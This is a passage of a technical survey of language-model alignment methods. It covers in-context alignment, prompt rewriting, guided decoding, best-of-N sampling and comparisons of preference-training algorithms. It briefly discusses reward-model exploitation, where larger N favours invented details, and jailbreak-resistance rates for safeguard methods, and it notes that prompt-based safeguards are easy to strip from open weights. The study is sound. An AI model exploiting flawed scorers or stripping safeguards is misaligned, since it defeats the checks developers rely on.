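With URIAL, the two stronger base models outscored their official aligned versions. Style made a large difference to the scores, but length may have too. Llama-2-7B's answers averaged 200 words with URIAL and 87 with plain examples, and automatic judges often give longer answers higher scores.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with nine base models on MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench conversation has two turns, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. The table shows five of the models.

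| Base model | URIAL, turn 1 | Fine-tuned version, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | Fine-tuned version, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and the older Mistral model, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own study. It lost the second turn with all nine models, partly because its examples are all single questions. When Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn examples under a separate heading, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, still a point below the fine-tuned version's.

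Much of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always picked the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings and no examples, a later Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The fine-tuned version did about equally well under all the decoding settings, so fine-tuning seems to make good text likely even with more random sampling.

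The content of the examples matters as well as their style. With six good examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81. When each question was paired with the answer to a different question, the score fell to 2.13, below the 6.25 it reached without examples. Adding more good examples raised the score until it levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

Zhao and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same data. For Mistral-7B, the two gave almost the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better with more. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Fine-tuning did better on the second turn with both models, even though the examples had only one turn. A developer with 20 good examples may therefore do well to put them in the prompt, at least for single questions. The comparison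 didn't include preference training.

### Rewriting the user's request

A developer can also improve the prompt. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023) describes BPO, which trains a separate model on pairs of weaker and better prompts to rewrite what users type. For the Reddit post, this model might turn "Summarise this" into "Summarise this post in two sentences, including the writer's situation and what he wants to know." A model that would have left out the date, as summary C does, would then be more likely to include it.

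BPO raised win rates against the original models by 22% for ChatGPT and 10% for GPT-4, both of which had weights that outside developers could not change. When the methods were compared on the same models, BPO also outperformed PPO and DPO, and combining it with either one brought further gains. BPO and preference training therefore seem to fix partly different problems. Rewriting a prompt can make a vague request specific, but it can also add requirements the user never had, and it can't teach the model anything that doesn't fit in a prompt.

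Retrieval is useful when the right answer depends on local rules. Gao and colleagues describe a method that looks up the norms most relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. If a norm changes, the developer edits a document instead of retraining the model.

### Changing the next token

To use the formula for the ideal policy, a program would need *Z*(*x*), a sum over all possible responses. If it works one token at a time, it needs only a sum over the vocabulary, which is easy:

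$$p(v\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{V(v)/\beta}}{\sum_{v'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v'\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{V(v')/\beta}}$$

Here *v* is a possible next token and *V*(*v*) estimates how good the finished response will be if the program picks it. Suppose a summary of the Reddit post so far consists of the word "My", and the model is choosing between three words:

| Next word | Original probability | Estimated final label | With β = 0.5 | With β = 0.1 |
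|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 20% | 0.8 | 38.8% | 92.5% |
| friend | 30% | 0.5 | 32.0% | 6.9% |
| girlfriend | 50% | 0.2 | 29.2% | 0.6% |

The original model would most likely have started writing the false summary D. With a small β, it almost always continues with "first", as in "My first date is tomorrow."

If *V* were exact, picking tokens this way would reproduce the ideal policy. The exact value is β log 𝔼[exp(*r*/β)], averaged over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. The plain average reward is easier to estimate but gives too little weight to tokens that only occasionally lead to an excellent response. The main difficulty with either is judging a text after one word. An ordinary reward model is trained on finished responses, so its score for "My girlfriend" may mean very little. Methods such as ARGS and GenARM therefore use rewards for individual tokens.

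*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPAD, a method that needs no reward model. OPAD runs the same model with and without a written principle in the prompt, such as "Do not invent facts." The reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the principle to its probability without it. (The full formula adds the same quantity for the previous token, but this is equal for all candidates and cancels.) OPAD then takes the probabilities with the principle and shifts them further toward the tokens that the principle made more likely.

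Suppose the principle raises the probability of "first" from 20% to 30%, lowers that of "girlfriend" from 50% to 40% and leaves "friend" at 30%. With a β of 1, OPAD would give "first" 42%, "girlfriend" 30% and "friend" 28%. The method assumes that the model can already follow the principle but does so too weakly. If the model misinterprets the principle, OPAD amplifies the error. OPAD also has to run the model twice for every token.

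A small aligned model can also supply the signal. Pan and colleagues describe methods that combine the next-token scores of an aligned model with those of a reference model, and one called Nudging, which pairs a large base model with a much smaller aligned one. If alignment changes only a small share of tokens, as Lin and colleagues found, a small model might provide those tokens while the large one provides the knowledge. But all these methods need the main model's next-token probabilities, which many closed services don't return in full.

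### Going back when a response goes wrong

In ordinary decoding, a token is final once the program has picked it. If the model has written "My girlfriend of three years" by mistake, the rest of the summary will probably build on the error. *RAIN* (2023) lets the program go back. It searches a tree of possible continuations, in which each branch adds a short run of tokens, by alternating between moving forward and returning to earlier branches. The model itself evaluates the text, so RAIN needs no reward model. The program keeps continuations the model rates as helpful and drops those it rates as harmful.

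This works only as well as the model can judge its own writing. If the model judges that the post describes a three-year relationship, it will not go back. Later methods replaced the self-evaluation with a reward model chosen for the user's preferences. TreeBoN combines the search with best-of-N, extending the most promising partial responses and dropping weak ones early.

### Picking the best of N

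Best-of-N sampling draws N complete responses, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The model's own output distribution stays the same, but the returned responses follow a different distribution, and the divergence between the two has a simple formula.

Let *v* be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single sample, *v* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N falls below *v* only if all N samples do, which has a probability of *v*ᴺ, so its density at *v* is N*v*ᴺ⁻¹. The logarithm of this density is the log-ratio of the response, and averaging it gives the divergence:

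$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nv^{N-1}\log\left(Nv^{N-1}\right)dv=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula assumes that scores never tie and that no single response has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) drops the assumption about probabilities and shows that without it, the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if the model always writes the same response, best-of-N changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

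| N | Divergence, at most (nats) | Share of the model's responses that the chosen one matches or beats, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

The divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Each row requires the program to generate and score four times as many responses as the one above it, but the gain soon shrinks.

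Suppose a model writes only the four summaries of the Reddit post, each a quarter of the time, and a scorer gives each one its true label. Best-of-4 would return A 68% of the time, B 25%, C 6% and D 0.4%. The average label would rise from 0.525 to 0.797, with a divergence of 0.59. The ideal policy with the same divergence would average 0.805, so best-of-4 achieves about 97% of the possible gain.

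The factor N*v*ᴺ⁻¹ equals N times exp((N − 1) log *v*), which has the same form as the ideal policy's formula. With continuous scores, best-of-N is therefore exactly the ideal policy for a reward of log *v* and a β of 1/(N − 1). It falls short of the ideal policy for the real reward only to the extent that the real reward differs from log *v*.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated how much reward any method can gain for a given divergence. Under the ideal policy, the log-ratio of a response is its reward divided by β, minus log *Z*(*x*). Averaging this under the ideal policy and under the reference model, and subtracting one from the other, gives the exact gain:

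$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

Earlier work had found that the gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, but proved this only as an upper limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also expressed the gain in a form that developers can estimate before training, using the reference model's responses and their rewards. About 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough.

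They then compared this limit with best-of-N, PPO and GRPO on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model and answering dangerous prompts safely with a seven-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N stayed close to the limit for every N from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO fell well short of it at every divergence tested, even though the team searched widely for good settings and reported the best runs.

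This result concerns reward per unit of divergence and doesn't account for the compute each query takes. The divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N, so reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses to every prompt. A trained policy can reach the same divergence while generating one response per query. Reward is also not the same as human preference, and the experiments didn't measure which summaries people preferred.

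### Why a larger N exploits a flawed scorer

Suppose 1% of a model's summaries contain a convincing invented detail, and the reward model wrongly gives these summaries its highest scores. Best-of-N then returns such a summary whenever there is at least one among the N samples, which happens 4% of the time with N = 4, 15% with N = 16, 47% with N = 64 and 92% with N = 256. As N grows, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true quality eventually falls.

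Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a general version in terms of the penalty β. If the scorer overrates a response by *e*, the policy that is optimal under the flawed scores multiplies that response's odds by an extra exp(*e*/β). An error of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 1.8 when β is 0.5 and by 20 when β is 0.1. Best-of-N acts like a β of 1/(N − 1), so raising N has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues also saw this effect in training.

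Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if their errors differ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with *n* models, the gap between the true reward and what a perfect scorer would achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The proof assumes that the errors average out to zero. If all the models learned from raters who overlooked invented details, they would share that error, and averaging would not remove it.

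### Choosing a model or prompt for several samples

The best prompt for sampling one response may be a poor one for best-of-N. Suppose one prompt makes a model write summaries that all have a label of 0.6, while a second gives 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. With a single sample, the first prompt is better, averaging 0.6 against 0.5. With best-of-4 and an accurate scorer, the second is better, averaging 0.85. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) shows that choosing a prompt without considering how many responses the program will sample can lead to poor alignment, and proposes a method that takes this number into account.

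Preference training has a similar effect when it makes a model repeat itself. Cai and Zheng consider a model that writes *k* responses and lets the user choose. They prove that it can guarantee a win rate of *k*/(*k* + 1) against any model that writes one response, or 80% for four responses. No method can guarantee more, because the rival could sample from the same distribution, which would make all *k* + 1 responses equally likely to be the user's favourite.

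Extra samples may barely help a model trained by Nash learning. If 51% of readers prefer one style of summary and 49% prefer another, the model may write only in the majority's style, and four summaries in that style are no better than one. A model that wrote each style half the time would include any given reader's preferred style in 94% of batches of four. Training that removes variety can therefore improve the first response while making additional ones nearly useless.

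### Correcting a finished response

A second model can also correct the main model's answer. *Aligner* (2024) trains such a model to turn an original response into a better one. This corrector needs only the text of the request and the response, so it works on closed models. Given summary C, for example, it could keep the question about what to bring and add that this is a first date.

*Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same idea one sentence at a time. Its loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred text:

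$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathcal{A}(y^2\mid y^1,\,q+p)\big]$$

Here 𝒜 is the corrector, *q* is the question, *p* is the answer so far, *y*¹ is the main model's next sentence and *y*² is the preferred version. The corrector copies a good sentence and rewrites a bad one. The main model can then continue from the corrected text, so an early mistake does less damage and the corrector has to contribute less knowledge of its own.

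Correcting a response is often easier than writing one, but the corrector can introduce errors, which evaluations have to test for separately. In *Aligner*'s helpfulness test, for instance, the judge was told to ignore safety and avoid ties, so a win there doesn't mean the corrected response is also safer.

A model can also revise its responses using written feedback. In Test-Time Preference Optimization, a method from 2025, a reward model scores several responses, and the program shows the language model the best and the worst. The language model explains why one is better, suggests improvements and writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. With the Reddit summaries, it might write that A mentions the date while D includes a made-up relationship, then produce a version of A that also says the two met at a festival.

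This goes further than best-of-N, which can only return something the model has already written. The criticism acts like a gradient in training, but the improvement lasts only for the current query. The model has to be able to turn criticism into a better draft. If the scorer gives higher scores to invented details, the feedback will lead the model to add more of them.

### How do these methods compare with training?

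Pan and colleagues tested one method from each stage on Llama-2-7B-chat, together with SafeDecoding, which they count as a fine-tuning method. URIAL acts on the prompt, SCANS changes the model's internal activations during decoding, and RA-LLM randomly deletes parts of a request and checks whether it still looks safe. The two middle columns show how often the model resisted harmful requests.

| Method | Plain harmful requests | Requests designed to bypass safeguards | Harmless questions refused |
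|---|---|---|---|
| No additional method | 99.8% | 37.6% | 5.1% |
| SafeDecoding | 100% | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| URIAL | 99.3% | 66.6% | 15.9% |
| SCANS | 99.3% | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| RA-LLM | 100% | 98.0% | 36.1% |

SCANS did best overall, resisting nearly all the attacks while refusing fewer harmless questions than the original model. But Llama-2-7B-chat had already gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, which is why it resisted almost every plain request from the start. The table shows that training-free methods can add to a trained model's safety, but not that they can replace the training. It also covers only one model and one fine-tuning method.

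The evidence on helpfulness is similar. URIAL matched official chat models from 2023 on single questions but fell behind newer ones, and BPO worked best when combined with PPO or DPO. Of these methods, best-of-N compares best with PPO and GRPO, but only if one ignores the compute each query needs.

### When is it worth paying for every query?

Whether best-of-N sampling takes less compute than training depends on how many queries the model will answer. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per query. Over 10,000 queries, that is 150,000 extra responses, as many as Wu and colleagues sampled in a whole GRPO run with groups of two. Training also takes compute for the updates, so the break-even point is higher than 10,000 queries, but a popular service would pass it quickly. Developers can avoid generating extra responses for every query by fine-tuning the model on its best-of-N responses,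 as RAFT does.

Prompts need much less computation per query, especially if the program stores the processed text, but they take up space in the context window. URIAL's 1,011 tokens would fill about a quarter of the 4,096-token window of Llama-2 models. Context windows have since grown much larger, but the levelling-off in Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggests that using the extra room for more examples would bring little benefit.

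Training-free methods are easy to reverse and to adapt to different users. A hospital and a games company can use the same model with different instructions, and a developer can undo a mistake by deleting a paragraph from the prompt. Safeguards added this way are also easy to remove. If the weights are public, a user can run the model without the safety prompt or the corrector.

Fixed weights also limit what a model can learn. If a model rarely writes an acceptable answer to a hard question, best-of-16 will usually have none to choose from, and this does not improve as more users ask. GRPO updates the weights, so each success makes the next more likely. Pan and colleagues add that a model may need some fine-tuning before training-free methods work at all, and that methods which alter internal activations can harm its performance on other tasks. Lin and colleagues, who make the strongest case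 for prompting, still expect mathematics, programming and work as an interactive agent to require training.

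## Does the number of samples predict which method works better?

The number of samples is a poor predictor of which method works better. In controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026, results depended more on whether the policy trained on fresh responses and on how good the judge was. The main exception is training on stored pairs, where pair-wise losses have done better than point-wise ones.

Most early comparisons were between DPO and PPO, and PPO scored slightly higher on several benchmarks. But PPO also differs from DPO in training on newly generated responses and using a reward model, so its higher scores are weak evidence about whether the number of samples matters.

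### Seventeen methods with equal tuning

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave 17 algorithms the same tuning budget, trying three values for each of three settings. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, and ran DPO online so it also learned from new responses. They used a seven-billion-parameter model to compare the outputs with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table gives the win rates for nine methods.

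| Method | Family | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Point-wise | 57% | 59% |
| PPO | Point-wise | 58% | 59% |
| DRO | Point-wise | 61% | 58% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Point-wise | 69% | 69% |
| SLiC | Pair-wise | 48% | 52% |
| IPO | Pair-wise | 69% | 51% |
| DPO | Pair-wise | 69% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of N samples | List-wise in its selection | 68% | 58% |
| GRPO | List-wise | 75% | 68% |

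The families' win rates overlap almost completely. On summaries, win rates span 12 points among the point-wise methods and 21 among the pair-wise ones. REINFORCE with a baseline, one of the oldest and simplest methods, tied with DPO on both tasks. GRPO's lead on summaries is hard to interpret, because testing on 200 prompts leaves a margin of error of about six points on each win rate and the judge was right only about 70% of the time.

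### Fresh responses against stored ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of fresh responses more directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used one copy of the model to generate responses and another to learn from them, and varied how often the generating copy received the latest weights. It received no new weights in offline training, new weights after every update in online training, and new weights every 5, 10 or 100 updates in semi-online training.

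All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and DPO trained on one right and one wrong answer picked at random. In chat, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. GRPO, in a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, trained on the whole group. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

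| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, online | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

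(The paper's main chat table has two column headings in the wrong order, and a later table gives the right one.)

Moving DPO online raised the four scores by 5.0, 3.2, 23.4 and 12.2 points. Online DPO and GRPO differed by at most 3.9 points, and each scored higher on some tests. Using fresh responses therefore changed the scores three to eight times as much as switching between a pair-wise and a list-wise method.

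The responses can come from a slightly older copy of the model. In mathematics, refreshing that copy every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, and doing it less often makes it possible to generate many responses in parallel. In chat, where one pass through the prompts took only 32 updates, refreshing the copy every 100 updates made training unstable.

Online training can reduce the variety of a policy's responses. In the mathematics runs, the policy's choice of next tokens became much less varied under both DPO and GRPO. This fits the theoretical result by Chen and colleagues that repeatedly training a policy on its own responses can lead it to produce only a few of them.

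### Changing one choice at a time

A team at NVIDIA built a framework in which the objective, the number of responses, their source and the judge can each change separately. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, train the gap between two implicit scores to match the gap between two rewards:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{D}\Big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\;\Big\|\;\eta\,\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

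Here η scales the rewards and 𝔻 measures distance. Several known methods are special cases. IPO uses the squared distance and replaces the reward gap with a fixed target. DPO uses a divergence between two predicted win probabilities and sets the target gap to infinity. With the squared distance, newly sampled responses and η = 1, the method is leave-one-out REINFORCE.

The framework, RPO, also accepts longer lists. When the divergence is the distance, RPO gives the softmax loss with target shares proportional to exp(η*r*), the exponential version that Liu and colleagues did not test in LiPO. With an η of 1, the targets for the four Reddit summaries are 35.0%, 25.9%, 23.4% and 15.7%. Subtracting the policy's current shares gives coefficients of +0.094 for A, −0.086 for B, +0.025 for C and −0.032 for D.

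Sun and colleagues compared the methods using a 340-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The same model labelled the training data and judged the final outputs, so the test measures how well each method satisfies the preferences behind its labels. The table shows win rates against the SFT model for Llama 3 models of two sizes. In the rows marked "learned", the training runs had no access to the 340-billion-parameter model and instead used a reward model trained on the stored preferences.

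| Objective | Responses per prompt | Source | Scorer | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 2 | Stored | Judge | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| DPO | 2 | Stored | Judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 2 | Stored | Judge | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| RPO, squared distance | 2 | Stored | Judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| RPO, squared distance | 4 | Stored | Judge | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| RPO, squared distance | 4 | Fresh | Judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
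| RPO, squared distance | 4 | Fresh | Learned | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| RPO, divergence | 2 | Stored | Judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, divergence | 4 | Stored | Judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, divergence | 4 | Fresh | Judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RPO, divergence | 4 | Fresh | Learned | 57.3% | 52.9% |

The scorer had the largest effect. Replacing the judge with the learned reward model lowered performance by 21 to 33 points and removed almost all of the gain over the SFT model. During training, the reward model's scores rose while the judge's scores fell. At 70 billion parameters, DPO on stored pairs won 81.7% of comparisons, while the best online run with the reward model won 52.9%. Fresh responses therefore help only if the scorer is reliable. Sun and colleagues trained their reward model in a simple way, so a better one would probably narrow the gap.

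With the judge available, fresh responses added 2 to 18 points. Going from two stored responses to four had no consistent effect on the win rate, which changed by +1.1 and −1.6 points with the divergence and by −3.2 and +4.0 points with the squared distance. The 70-billion-parameter figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points there may be noise.

The choice between one and two responses mattered more than that between two and four. DPO beat KTO by 4.7 points with the smaller model and 12.8 with the larger one. But two pair-wise objectives, SimPO and the squared distance, also differed by 8.3 and 7.5 points, so a method's family only partly predicts how well it works.

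### Why longer lists add so little

Sun and colleagues built their stored pairs by generating several responses to each prompt, taking the highest-scoring one as the winner and picking the loser at random from the rest. Choosing the winner from a list had thus improved the data before pair-wise training began. Lanchantin and colleagues did much the same in chat, pairing the best response with the worst. A developer can therefore generate many responses to each prompt and still train on only two of them.

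Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to make better use of the group of answers sampled for each mathematics problem. They paired every right answer with every wrong one and averaged the DPO losses, but this made no substantial difference compared with using a single random pair. Adding the GRPO loss didn't help either, and GRPO itself did no better with groups of more than eight answers. The loss comparisons are a strong test because only the loss changed, while the answers and the checker stayed the same.

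Other experiments have found that longer lists help. In Zhou and colleagues' work on dialogue, using all pairs from lists of eight stored responses beat using a single pair by several points. Longer lists may help more when nobody has already selected the most informative pair.

### Does it help to use the scores themselves?

DPO uses only which response was preferred, while RPO also uses the size of the reward gap. With two stored responses, the divergence version of RPO did slightly worse than DPO at both model sizes, and the squared version did much worse. The scores gave RPO no advantage here, even though they came from the same model used to evaluate the results.

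How a loss uses the scores seems to matter more. With fresh responses, both versions of RPO used the same scores, but the divergence version led by 0.7 points with the smaller model and 7.2 points with the larger one. It was also more stable and moved away from the reference model more slowly. Scores have helped in other settings. For example, QRPO avoided the drift toward longer responses that affected DPO. How much scores matter compared with the choice of family therefore depends on the loss and on what the scores measure.

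### When comparing two responses does help

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) gives the best evidence that a method's family can matter. They trained models with point-wise and pair-wise losses on the same stored pairs, after the same kind of fine-tuning, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. Pair-wise losses did better on chat and mathematics, but the kind of score inside the loss made little difference. After tuning, no method clearly beat DPO.

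ORPO and a method called ASFT show what the comparison isolates. Both score a response by its log-odds, *o*, and without their fine-tuning terms they differ only in whether the two scores share one term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(o^+-o^-)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma(\beta o^+)-\log\sigma(-\beta o^-)$$

ORPO pushes the two scores apart, while ASFT compares each score with zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference in results to prompt-specific biases. For example, some prompts have only fairly predictable answers, and others have only unlikely ones. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the two log-odds on two such prompts, with a β of 1.

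| Average token probability, preferred and rejected | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.2 | +0.37 and −0.37 | +0.70 and −0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | +0.40 and −0.40 | +0.40 and −0.50 |

ORPO treats the two prompts almost the same way. ASFT mostly raises the probability of the preferred response on the first prompt and mostly lowers that of the rejected response on the second, although the quality of the responses could be the same for both prompts. DRO and QRPO need a normalising term for a similar reason.

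This also explains how REINFORCE with a baseline could match DPO in Spangher and colleagues' experiment. It handles one response at a time, but its baseline removes the part of the reward that comes from the prompt. The weakness is in point-wise losses that lack such a correction. This study also uses the label "point-wise" loosely, applying it to Cal-DPO, whose loss contains a DPO-like comparison as well as a separate target for each response.

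### Model size and formatting can reverse the order

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on school mathematics problems. The ranking of the methods changed completely between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models:

| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
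| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | – |

KTO beat DPO with the smaller model and lost to it with the larger one, so even the ranking of the families depends on model size. But much of the difference at seven billion parameters comes from formatting, because the test accepts answers only in a set format. When Li extracted answers more flexibly, SimPO's accuracy fell by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and that of fine-tuning rose by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, which removed nearly all of SimPO's lead. On a harder mathematics test, the five methods Li compared at the smaller size scored within 0.54 points of one another.

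Li also ran 20 pair-wise and related losses five times each at the smaller size and found none significantly better than DPO. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes accuracy by about one point, but the data don't support such a precise figure. Average accuracies ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%, and ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant under the strict test because the runs varied so much.

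The settings also favoured some losses. SimPO had the same β as DPO, 0.1, but it averages log-probabilities over tokens, so its scores are much smaller. To reach its margin of 0.5, the preferred response's average log-probability would have to exceed the rejected one's by 5, making its tokens about 148 times as likely on average. This may have contributed to SimPO's poor results with small models.

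GRPO's lead required more computation. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it used 46 times as much computation as offline training and did slightly worse than the best offline methods, probably because such a small model rarely writes a correct solution to learn from. None of these studies compared online and offline methods with equal computation, so some of the benefit of fresh responses comes from the extra computation.

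### Which families do developers combine?

Developers often combine several families in one recipe. *WildTrace* (October 2026), a paper on detecting a model's training data, describes modern post-training as a multi-stage process that typically involves supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, often with GRPO. With GRPO, such a recipe includes point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise methods.

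NVIDIA has used different families of methods for different models. According to Sun and colleagues, it trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with RPO on stored pairs and a later model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, with leave-one-out REINFORCE. DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1. Meta trained Llama 3 offline in rounds and collected new human preferences for each.

Sun and colleagues recommend online training when a developer has a strong reward model or an automatic checker, and repeated offline training when people can keep labelling new responses. Both improve with more rounds. On a second set of prompts, their best online method had a win rate of 85.5% after one round and 93.8% after three, and the gap between online and offline training narrowed with each round.

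Supervised fine-tuning is worth keeping as a separate stage, and it doesn't need much data. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that even ORPO, which was designed to work without a separate fine-tuning stage, did better with one. With only 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 examples, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with all of it.

The order of the later stages can matter far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same Llama model with online DPO on mathematics, chat or both:

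| Training data | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

When the model was trained on chat last, it lost everything it had gained in mathematics, because the reward model didn't check whether answers were correct. Training on mathematics last preserved most of the gains in both areas. This supports training on tasks with an automatic checker last, or mixing them in throughout, though the experiment covers only one model and two kinds of task.

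### Choosing a family

The available data and judge narrow the choice more than any general ranking of the families does.

| What the developer has | What to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single ratings, or thumbs up and down | KTO for good-or-bad labels, DRO or QRPO for scores | KTO roughly matched DPO with one response per prompt, and DRO beat KTO when scores were available |
| Stored pairs and no reliable judge for new responses | DPO | Gorbatovski and colleagues found pair-wise losses better on stored pairs, and DPO far outperformed online training with a learned reward model in the tests by Sun and colleagues |
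| Full rankings | DPO on all pairs, or LiPO-λ if the responses also have reliable scores | Liu and colleagues found list-wise DPO no better than DPO on pairs, and LiPO-λ slightly better |
| An automatic checker | GRPO or online DPO | Lanchantin and colleagues found the two about equal and both well ahead of offline DPO |
| A strong reward model | Online training with a small group of responses | Fresh responses raised win rates in every comparison by Sun and colleagues that kept the judge |
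| No access to the weights | A better prompt, or best-of-N if a scorer is available and queries are few | Prompt rewriting improved ChatGPT and GPT-4, and best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit in the tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues |
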